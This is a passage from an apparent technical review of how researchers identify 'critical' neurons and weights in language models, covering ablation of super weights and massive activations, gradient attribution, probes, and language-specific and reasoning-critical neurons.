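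Other researchers then found super weights, single weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the published super weights of five models, and all five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen purely by size and found no measurable effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily a super weight.

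Super weights and massive activations are parts of one mechanism. A super weight in the down projection connects one hidden unit to one entry, or channel, of the residual stream and helps produce the massive activation in that channel. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the steps in LLaMA 2 7B. An early MLP block measures how well a token's vector lines up with one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by a very large factor. Most tokens hardly line up with this direction, but the first token of a text almost always does, because it can attend only to itself and so the early attention blocks treat it the same way in every text. More than 98% of the vocabulary produces massive activations when placed first. Since later blocks only add to the residual stream, the huge values remain until a late block adds values of the opposite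 sign and cancels them.

In LLaMA 2 7B, the massive activations appear at the second layer and disappear at the thirty-first. LLaVA-1.5's language model is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 2, and Lu and colleagues found its critical neurons in the same two layers (numbered 1 and 30, counting from zero). The counts also match, since LLaMA 2 7B has massive activations in two channels and LLaVA-1.5 has two critical down-projection outputs in each of these layers. Comparing the channel numbers would show whether the critical outputs are the ones with massive activations.

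Qin and colleagues also found their critical neurons mostly in the down projection, near the beginning and end of each model. They attribute this to early layers extracting basic features, late layers assembling the output, and the down projection compressing information. Blocks that write massive activations and later erase them would produce the same pattern, and this explanation also predicts which layers should contain the critical neurons.

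Qin and colleagues distinguish the neurons they found from super weights, partly on the ground that removing super weights only reduces accuracy, while removing the neurons destroys language. The replication by Subramanian and colleagues undermines that contrast, because the 3,663-fold rise in OLMo-1B is larger than the roughly 2,200-fold rise in Qwen2.5-72B.

### Language ability, or a signal that other parts can use?

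Total collapse has two possible explanations. The neurons might hold specific content that the model needs for every sentence, such as knowledge of grammar, or they might give general support by keeping the signal in a range where the rest of the network can work. Qin and colleagues favour the first explanation. After the ablation, three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, and they take this to confirm that the neurons control core language processing. But losing general support could also reduce every score to zero, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

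The benchmarks can't show whether the damage destroyed a model's knowledge or only its ability to write answers, because they require readable text. One accepts only answers of the form "The answer is (X)", and several discard incoherent responses before scoring. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B produced a string of backslashes for every sample question, which scores zero regardless of how much knowledge remains. Tests that don't require writing give mixed results. After losing its super weights, OLMo-7B still had 60.5% accuracy, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had retained much of its knowledge. OLMo-1B fell to 27.0%, close to the level expected from guessing.

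Llama-3.2-1B reached a perplexity of 1.6 million, while a blind guess over the Llama 3 vocabulary has a perplexity of 128,256. On average, then, the model gave the correct token a much lower probability than a blind guess would. Missing information alone need not cause this. The ablation must also have pushed later layers into confident errors, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

Normalisation offers one explanation. Before each block, a transformer rescales the residual stream at every token to a fixed length:

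normalised h = √d × h ÷ (length of h)

where d is the number of entries. Take a vector with the four entries 1000, 1, 1 and 1. Normalisation turns it into roughly 2, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.002. If a researcher sets the 1000 to zero, the result is 0, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.15, so the three ordinary entries reach the next block almost 600 times larger than before. If the researcher changes 1000 to −1000 instead, they stay at 0.002.

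Qin and colleagues ran a test that fits this picture closely, although they ran it for another purpose. They multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by different factors:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.9 million | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Reversing the sign of these neurons did far less damage than zeroing them, although it would move the output twice as far if the output depended on them linearly. In Llama-3.3-70B, reversal raised perplexity less than fivefold, so by the tenfold threshold the seven neurons are not critical under this intervention. Their size seems to matter much more than their sign. This may also explain the subset test, since a token can still have one huge entry left, but nobody has shown this for these models.

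Qin and colleagues tried to rule out scale as the explanation by repeating the ablation with 16, 32 and 64 bits per number. The perplexities barely changed (1.73 million for Qwen2.5-0.5B at all three settings) and no value overflowed, which is good evidence that rounding errors and overflow don't cause the collapse. The neurons' size could still matter, because the example with 1000, 1, 1 and 1 comes out the same at any precision. Qin and colleagues also removed normalisation from Llama-3.2-1B one layer at a time, and perplexity after the ablation stayed between about 67,000 and 3.8 million. This test doesn't rule out scale either, because every other layer kept its normalisation in each run.

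### What the huge values do

Much of the work on massive activations since then concerns attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalisation makes a token with a few huge entries look nearly the same in every text, because it shrinks the other entries to almost nothing. Heads can learn to send their spare attention to this fixed pattern. Consistent with this account, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that in three models, massive activations always appear before the sink or together with it.

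A second proposal is that large activations keep a network stable when its input changes slightly. Each neuron has a boundary where its behavior switches, such as the point where ReLU starts to output positive numbers. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a large enough entry keeps a vector far from all these boundaries, so a small change to the input doesn't switch any neuron. They tested this by attacking a small language model with tiny input changes chosen to change its predictions. The intact model kept 59.4% of its predictions under attack. It kept 2.0% when its four largest activations were set to zero, and 57.3% when four random ones were. Zeroing the largest four also cut accuracy without an attack from 63.5% to 26.0%, so part of the lost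 stability may come from general damage to the model.

Both proposals describe general support. The strongest evidence for that reading comes from models that never develop massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. With extra normalisation, the largest activation was 92 and the perplexity was 10.0, and the model still formed attention sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another change to training that suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place. A model can therefore learn language equally well without massive activations, even though removing them from a finished model may make its performance collapse.

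Subramanian and colleagues found a similar gap between importance and content when they trained only selected weights of OLMo-1B on science questions. Training 4,096 of its largest weights, which they treat as super weights (those whose removal damages the model most), lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of random weights in the down projections raised it to 64.2%.

Not every model depends on its largest activations. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel makes LLaDA-8B, which doesn't generate text strictly from left to right, fall into repetitive loops, while removing the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B reduces its accuracy only a little. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier evidence that suppressing massive activations is harmless in some models. Researchers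 therefore have to test each model before calling its largest activations critical.

Qin and colleagues tested only multiples of the original activations of the neurons they found. The most useful missing experiment is mean ablation, which would hold these neurons at their average activations. If perplexity stayed normal, the model would need only a constant from them, not information about the text. However, massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so an average over all positions would be far too small at the first token and could itself cause a collapse. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which compares zero and mean replacement across several model families, avoids this problem by computing separate averages for starting tokens and for the rest.

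## Critical as a contribution estimated from gradients

Ablating neurons one at a time is slow. A neuron may matter at one word and not at the next, so a researcher may want to test each neuron at each token, which is far slower. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token in the language model Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Many researchers therefore use gradients to estimate each neuron's effect more quickly.

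### From a slope to an estimated ablation

Let f(u) be the output when a researcher sets one neuron's activation to u and lets every later layer respond. If the neuron's actual activation is a, then close to a the output is roughly a straight line:

f(u) ≈ f(a) + f′(a) × (u − a)

Here f′(a) is the gradient. Zero ablation means u = 0, which gives

f(a) − f(0) ≈ a × f′(a)

The right-hand side is activation times gradient. It estimates the total effect, because f includes the response of the later layers. To estimate the effect of mean ablation instead, the researcher replaces zero with the neuron's mean activation.

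The estimate is exact if the output is a straight line between 0 and a. It is too small if the output has levelled off, which is called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to an output of 1 − e^(−5u) at u = 1. Lowering u from 1 to 0 reduces the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so the estimate misses almost the whole effect. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports saturation in a real language model, where the gradients were too small to interpret.

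The estimate can also be too large. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1.1 and the next step outputs ReLU(activation − 1). The neuron adds only 0.1 to the output, but its score is 1.1, because the slope of 1 drops to 0 below an activation of 1. Neuron B in the four-neuron network has the same problem, with a score of 2 and an ablation effect of 0.2.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients reduce these errors by averaging the slope over many points between a baseline and the actual value:

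score = a × (average of f′(u) as u goes from 0 to a)

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this score to look for neurons that express single facts in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They measured each neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct answer to prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", taking the gradient at 20 points. They kept neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the same fact, which left about four of the model's 36,864 hidden MLP units per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for a similar number of neurons chosen by the size of their activations.

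Zeroing the neurons is not a fully independent test of the gradient-based scores. If only one neuron changes along the path, as in the paper's formula, the exact integral equals f(a) − f(0), which is the effect of zeroing that neuron. Doubling the activations is a better test because the path stops at the original value and so doesn't cover the doubled one. Doubling the neurons chosen by their gradient-based scores raised the probability by 31.17%, while doubling those chosen by activation size lowered it by 1.27%.

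*How Important Is a Neuron?* takes a different path. There, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) define a neuron's conductance by moving the network's input, for example from a black image to a photograph, and letting the neuron change with it:

conductance = sum over small steps of (change in the neuron's activation) × (gradient of the output with respect to the neuron)

The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the black image.

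The choice of path can greatly change the score. In the four-neuron network, moving x from 0 to 1 gives B a conductance of 2, because B rises by 1, the slope stays at 2 and the backup neuron C stays silent. Moving B alone from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 gives 0.2, because C makes up for most of B's absence. D never changes with the input, so its conductance is zero, but moving D alone gives 3. Describing a score as "integrated gradients" is therefore incomplete without specifying the path.

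Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several scores with the effect of ablation in an image classifier, using 100 photographs and treating each feature map as a neuron. The correlation with the drop in the predicted class's logit was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. The researchers warn that the test favours activation times gradient, because that score roughly estimates the effect of removing one feature map at a time. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance feature maps was enough to change the prediction.

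### Attribution patching: a contrast and an effect

Attribution patching estimates what would happen if a neuron took its activation from another input. The score is

(activation on the original input − activation on the alternative input) × gradient

According to Kramár and colleagues, two forward runs and one backward calculation give this score for every neuron on a pair of prompts.

Since the score is a product, it is zero if either factor is zero. The four-neuron network, with x = 1 as the original input and x = 0 as the alternative, has examples of both:

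| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Attribution patching score | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only B both differs between the two inputs and affects the output. A differs too but has no effect on the output, while D affects the output but is the same for both inputs.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) explains the score with the prompts "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb, and the gradient filters these neurons out.

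They used the score to test whether language models separate language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, as the human brain appears to. They wrote pairs of prompts for 46 tasks and scored the hidden MLP units of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

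Han and colleagues then tested the estimates by intervention. While a model did one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with those the neurons would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The difference was weakest, and not statistically significant, for social reasoning, where the intervention lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere.

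The pattern held under other kinds of ablation, but the effects were much smaller. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons' activations with those from the alternative prompt lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Replacing them with their means lowered it by 8.0 points, and replacing them with zeros lowered it by 6.2. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards a specific wrong answer, and therefore much of the larger drop is what Li and Janson call spoofing.

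The low overlap between domains concerns only neurons whose activation differs between the two prompts of a pair. A neuron that every task needs, but that has the same activation on both prompts, scores zero, as D does, so the tasks may share many other neurons. Overlap also depends on the cut-off. With the top 5% of neurons, it was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Differences in vocabulary probably don't explain the whole pattern. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

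### Large changes and cancelling effects

The straight-line estimate gets worse as the change in activation grows. If δ is the change, the largest part of the error is usually

½ × f″(a) × δ²

where f″ measures how quickly the slope itself changes. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples this error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error, mainly for attention heads, in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small.

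Most of the error came from the layers after the patched component, so the shape of a neuron's own activation function is a weak indicator of how reliable its score is. Zhang and Wang therefore calculate the error term for the whole network and add it to the estimate. This helps most when the change is moderate. For Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task, the error fell from 7.41% to 0.62%. For Pythia-410M on a task with very large changes, one correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 18%. The correction reduced errors by 56% to 67% for MLP neurons measured before their non-linear function, but only by 2% to 7% for neurons measured after it, where the response was already close to linear.

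Kramár and colleagues found that gradient estimates can also miss a neuron when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −10, an error of about 11%, the estimated total is zero. They reduce this problem by repeating the calculation with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, so that the two effects no longer cancel every time.

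A recommended approach is to shortlist neurons using gradients, then patch them to check their actual effects. This identifies neurons whose effects the gradients overestimated, but not important neurons left off the shortlist. Patching random groups of the remaining neurons limits how much could have been missed.

### Gradients compared with activation frequency

A simpler way to find neurons for a topic is to count how often each neuron is active on texts about it. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, give two reasons not to do this for culture. Counting treats negative activations as inactivity, although they can carry information. It is also better suited to a property present at every token, such as the language of a text, than to cultural content, which may appear at only a few tokens.

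They instead multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the probability of the correct answer to questions about everyday life in 16 countries. This score is also high for neurons that help with multiple-choice questions in general or that respond to the name of a country. To remove the general multiple-choice neurons, they subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the questions. To remove the country-name neurons, they excluded those that scored highly on reading exercises whose answer was a country named in the passage.

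Masking the 8,087 neurons that remained in Gemma-3-12B, less than 1% of the total, cut accuracy on new cultural questions from 64.2% to 37.9% (guessing gives 25%). Masking random neurons left it at 63.6%. Masking the selected neurons changed scores on two tests of general language understanding by less than three points. The effect was much less specific to cultural questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on commonsense questions also fell from 76.7% to 52.0%, compared with 72.8% when random neurons were masked.

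These results support Yamamoto and colleagues' choice of neurons, but they are weak evidence that gradients identify critical neurons better than activation frequency does. When the team masked neurons chosen by an earlier frequency-based method, the effect was negligible, but they could not reproduce that method's published results and did not explain the discrepancy. The earlier work had also measured perplexity instead of accuracy on questions.

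Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared scores more fairly by putting them all through the same test. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly scored highly on the same prompts. A group counted as explaining a prompt if removing the group changed the prediction and keeping it while removing nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction. Groups found by activation times gradient explained 9.94% of prompts, and those found by gradients alone explained 6.31%. Groups found by activation size alone explained 2.72%, slightly less than the 2.91% for randomly shuffled groups.

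They also checked their score against neurons that earlier researchers had found by a different method. Those researchers had identified 28 neurons in one layer that carry out addition, and had found that the model uses them for months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums. Shilov and colleagues ranked the 14,336 neurons in the layer by average score and looked at the top 40:

| Task | Known neurons | In the top 40 | Recovered |
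|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

A random choice of 40 would contain less than one known neuron on average, so the score finds relevant neurons. But more than half of the top 40 for addition were not on the list, and the comparison can't show whether these are false positives or neurons that the earlier method missed.

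### An audit of seven rankings

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the weight-matrix rows in the attention and MLP blocks of five language models, then tested each ranking by deleting the rows rated unimportant. Each row produces one output of its matrix. They compared seven rankings. Two used attribution, one through integrated gradients and the other through layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and distributes credit backwards through the layers. A third averaged these two. Of the other four, one used mean activation, one used the size of the weights, one used the size of the weights combined with their inputs, and one was random.

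They then zeroed rows without retraining, starting from the bottom of the ranking in one set of runs and from the top in another. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows removed. Stability is the correlation between the ranking based on 8 passages of text and the ranking based on 128.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
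| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weights and inputs | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Average of the two | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

Removing the highest-ranked rows ruined the model under every ranking, so removing the lowest-ranked rows is a more informative test. Mean activation ranked last some rows that the model could not work without. The two rankings that failed this test were also the two most stable across different texts, so stability is poor evidence that a ranking is right.

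A control experiment weakens the case for LRP. Removing the same number of rows from each layer as LRP did, but choosing them at random, gave a perplexity of 459, better than LRP's 830. On this model, LRP's advantage over mean activation therefore seems to come from how many rows it removes from each layer, not which ones. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, far worse than the method's 97.8, so its choice of rows mattered.

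Eswar and colleagues also looked for rows that push a model to comply with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top 2% of rows by LRP raised refusals of hateful requests from about 49% to 81%. Zeroing random rows from the same layers gave a refusal rate of 27% on average. Zeroing the top rows by integrated gradients also produced refusals, although the two methods shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows. Neither set can be called the model's refusal neurons, since a nearly separate set has the same effect. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim only that zeroing these rows is enough to cause refusals, not that the rows are necessary or unique.

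A high gradient score also doesn't guarantee that a neuron is a good place to edit. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) tried to repair errors in code-writing models, using the same kind of patch and the same number of neurons for each ranking method. For one small model and one set of tasks, two gradient-based rankings reached 64.0% and 68.6%, while a ranking based on contrasts in meaning reached 74.6%.

Redundancy also limits what a score can show about a single neuron. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed most predictions substantially. When they kept only these six and a few constantly active neurons in the same layers, removing any one of the six made almost no difference. A correct estimate of each neuron's effect would therefore be close to zero. Their method could still find the group because it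 keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer, however low the scores are. A single cut-off for the whole network might have discarded all six.

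## Critical as carrying information about a property

Under information-based definitions, a neuron is more critical the more its activation reveals about the input, such as whether a picture shows a dog, or the outcome, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Researchers measure this by recording activations on labelled examples without altering the network, so the scores can't show whether the network uses the information. Different scores also often give conflicting results, because each is sensitive to a different kind of change in activation.

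### Four measures applied to three neurons

Suppose an image classifier sees dogs, cats, cars and buses equally often. Three of its neurons have these average activations, with almost no variation within a class:

| Neuron | Dog | Cat | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The class selectivity index compares a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average over the other classes, μ_rest:

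selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same response to every class) to 1 (a response to one class only). For Q, it is (4 − 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.33.

Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the class Z disappears once the activation h is known:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The entropy H is the average of −log₂ of the probability of the class that occurs, which is 2 bits for four equally likely classes. Q's activation identifies the class, so Q carries all 2 bits. R narrows four classes to two and carries 1 bit. P identifies dogs but doesn't distinguish among the other three classes, so it carries 0.81 bits.

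The Probeless method uses differences between mean activations. With more than two classes, it sums the absolute differences over all pairs of classes.

Activation-frequency measures count how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each class, regardless of its size. Dividing these frequencies by their sum gives shares whose entropy is low if the neuron is active mainly for one class.

| Measure | P | Q | R |
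|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of mean differences | 12 | 10 | 40 |
| Activation-frequency entropy (bits, low means specific) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Q is the most informative neuron but comes last on the other three measures. Selectivity is high when a neuron singles out one class, so a neuron that carries a little information about every class scores low, even if a few dozen such neurons could identify the class together. Q is always above zero, so its activation frequency is the same for every class. R has the largest mean differences partly because its activations are large. Dividing its activations by ten would cut that score from 40 to 4 and leave the other three measures unchanged.

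Mutual information avoids these problems, but it doesn't show which classes a neuron distinguishes, and it is hard to estimate from few examples. Researchers have also compared such measures with ablation in image classifiers and language models, and the two approaches often rank neurons differently.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

A linear probe considers all the neurons at once. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) gives its formula for the probability of a label l, such as "noun":

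P(l) = exp(θ_l · z) ÷ (sum of exp(θ_m · z) over all labels m)

Here z is the list of activations and θ_l holds one weight per neuron for label l. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) ranks neurons by these weights, counting each entry of a layer's output vector as a neuron. The 2021 study then retrains the probe on only the top neurons, adding more until its accuracy is close to that of a probe that uses all of them.

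A probe's weight on a neuron is an imperfect measure of how much information the neuron carries about the property. If the neuron's activations were ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size would contribute the same amount to the probe's output. And if a fourth neuron, S, is an exact copy of R, the weight can fall entirely on either one or be split between them. A low weight may therefore mean only that another neuron carries the same information.

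Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe handles duplicates differently. The researcher fits a normal distribution to the activations for each label and uses Bayes' rule to predict the label:

P(l | z) is proportional to P(l) × (density of z under the distribution for l)

The search starts with the neuron that predicts best on its own, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the prediction most. It needs only a single fit to all the neurons, because that fit also gives the distribution for every smaller set.

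The search might select R first from P, R and S, for 1 bit. It would then add P, which contributes another half a bit by separating dogs from cats, and leave out S. But the network may use S and not R. The search can also miss neurons that are informative only in combination. Suppose a sentence is a question exactly when one of two neurons is active and the other is not. Each neuron alone may carry no information, so the search may gain nothing by selecting either one first. Normal distributions also fit a neuron's activity poorly when it is zero most of the time.

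A probe can also succeed by memorising the part of speech of each common word. It will then do well on new sentences containing the same words, even if the activations encode only which word is present. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, recommends checking for this with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. These tasks give each word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels too, its success on the real property may come from memorisation.

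The probe may also have found something that merely accompanies the property. In an experiment Yetman discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using activations from a LLaMA model. The probes did well until they were tested on negated versions of the statements, where accuracy dropped sharply and some probes fell below chance. They had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in general.

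A successful probe does at least guarantee some information. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the fact that a probe's expected loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known:

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's expected loss)

If a probe predicts four equally likely classes with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.5 bits, the activations must carry at least 1.5 bits of information about the class. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe might succeed.

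For a whole layer, however, the amount of information about a property can be a poor measure of what the network has computed, because processing can make information easier to extract but can't add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence.

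### Language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used activation frequency to look for neurons that serve particular languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language through several models and recorded how often each hidden MLP unit was above zero. If p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active, and q_k is p_k divided by the sum of these shares over all languages, its language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is

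LAPE = −(sum of q_k × log q_k over all languages)

Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE. LAPE is calculated from normalized activation frequencies, so it doesn't reflect how active a neuron is overall. A neuron active only on French tokens has a LAPE of zero whether it is active on 60% of them or 0.1%. They therefore also required each neuron to be active on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language, which was 51.5% for LLaMA-2 70B.

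This gave about 23,000 neurons in that model, a total set by the selection rule, which keeps 1% of the model's 2.29 million neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the method depends heavily on its thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a "language-specific" neuron may also serve several languages. About a quarter of the neurons Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were the same.

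LAPE doesn't test use, so Tang and colleagues tested it separately by setting the neurons to zero. GPT-4 then graded the answers of LLaMA-2 70B from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

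Answers in each language scored lowest when Tang and colleagues removed that language's own neurons, so these neurons both carry information about the language and are important for the output. The language labels are inexact, though, since removing the Spanish neurons lowered French scores almost as much as removing the French neurons did.

LAPE also can't separate a language from its writing system. When the Simplified Chinese neurons were set to zero, the model still followed a prompt to describe standing on top of Mount Everest, but it answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. Some of these neurons may therefore have more to do with the characters than with the language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also selects neurons by LAPE, takes a similar view, as its title indicates.

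### Reasoning-critical neurons

In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong and colleagues define reasoning-critical neurons as those that contribute positively to correct reasoning. That is a claim about the output, but they select the neurons by comparing activations in correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem:

score = average over pairs of (mean activation in the correct attempt − mean activation in the incorrect attempt)

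They keep a neuron only if its average activation is positive for one outcome and negative for the other. From these, they take the 50 with the largest absolute scores, about 0.03% of the hidden MLP units in Qwen3-1.7B.

The selection rule departs from the definition in two ways. It ignores the sign of the score, so it can select neurons that are more active when the reasoning fails. It also requires a neuron's average to change sign between correct and incorrect attempts, which can exclude very informative neurons. A neuron that averages 0.1 in correct attempts and −0.1 in incorrect ones meets this requirement, while one that averages 5 and 1 does not, although its difference is 20 times larger.

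To check that activations predict whether an attempt is correct, Dong and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token of each attempt. They report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (guessing gives 0.5). On problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-4B. On the easier AMC-12, it was 0.71 and 0.67, respectively.

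The activations therefore carry some information about correctness, but the evidence is limited. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the attempts, so the probes tested how the smaller models responded to another model's reasoning. The 120 AIME attempts came from only 15 problems, and the random split could put attempts at the same problem in both the training and test sets. A probe could then do well partly by recognising the right answer to a problem it had seen. The probes also used 131,072 neurons, so their scores are little evidence about the selected 50.

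In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues use a method called steering, which changes the activations of the 50 neurons as the model generates an answer. At every step, they add to each neuron's activation a fixed amount proportional to its score, which pushes it towards its typical level in correct attempts. A separate classifier turns steering on only if it predicts from the prompt that the model will fail.

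With steering, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on AIME-24 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on AIME-25. But after 15 problems had been set aside for finding the neurons, the tests had only 23 and 22 problems left, so each gain is three problems:

| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME-24: solved out of 23 | AIME-25: solved out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Reasoning-critical neurons | 14 | 12 |
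| Neurons with the largest probe weights | 10 | 11 |
| The same, steered only when failure is predicted | 12 | 9 |
| Random neurons | 8 | 6 |

Even if steering fixed three problems on an exam and spoiled none, that would be weak evidence, because three changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all help one time in eight. The scores are also sensitive to the prompt's wording. Leaving out "Let's think step by step" changed the unsteered scores from 11 to 7 and from 9 to 11. Without the phrase, steering still gained three problems on AIME-24 but none on AIME-25.

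Other results suggest a smaller benefit. On a larger set of 150 AIME problems, steering raised the number solved from 71 to 79. Dong and colleagues also ran a version of Qwen3-4B with the developer's recommended settings, which pick tokens partly at random, and averaged four runs. Steering then added only about one percentage point on each exam. The advantage over choosing neurons by probe weights isn't uniform either, since that method did better on AMC-12 (73.6% against 70.3%).

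### What steering shows about the unsteered model

If the gain is real, changing these 50 neurons can improve the model's answers, but that doesn't show that they produced the correct answers the model gave without steering. For example, in the four-neuron network, setting the silent backup C to 0.9 turns a "no" into a "yes", although C contributes nothing to any answer in the intact network.

Steering also adds the same amounts at every step, so its immediate effect is to add a fixed vector to the residual stream in each affected layer. Other neurons that could write the same vectors would work equally well. The control with random neurons shows that not every disturbance helps, but it can't show that these neurons normally serve this function.

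A direct test of the definition would be to hold the 50 neurons at their average activations in the unsteered model. If they contribute to correct reasoning by varying with it, accuracy should fall more than it does with 50 similar neurons held at their averages. Dong and colleagues don't report this test.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Reasoning*, ran a removal test on neurons chosen in a similar way. They sorted a LLaMA model's attempts at a question into correct and incorrect, and kept the quarter of hidden MLP units that were active most often. From these they took the fifth (5% of all units) whose average activation was highest in correct attempts compared with incorrect ones. Masking the neurons found for each question cut accuracy from 62.14% to 13.27%, while masking the same number of random neurons cut it to 41.89%.

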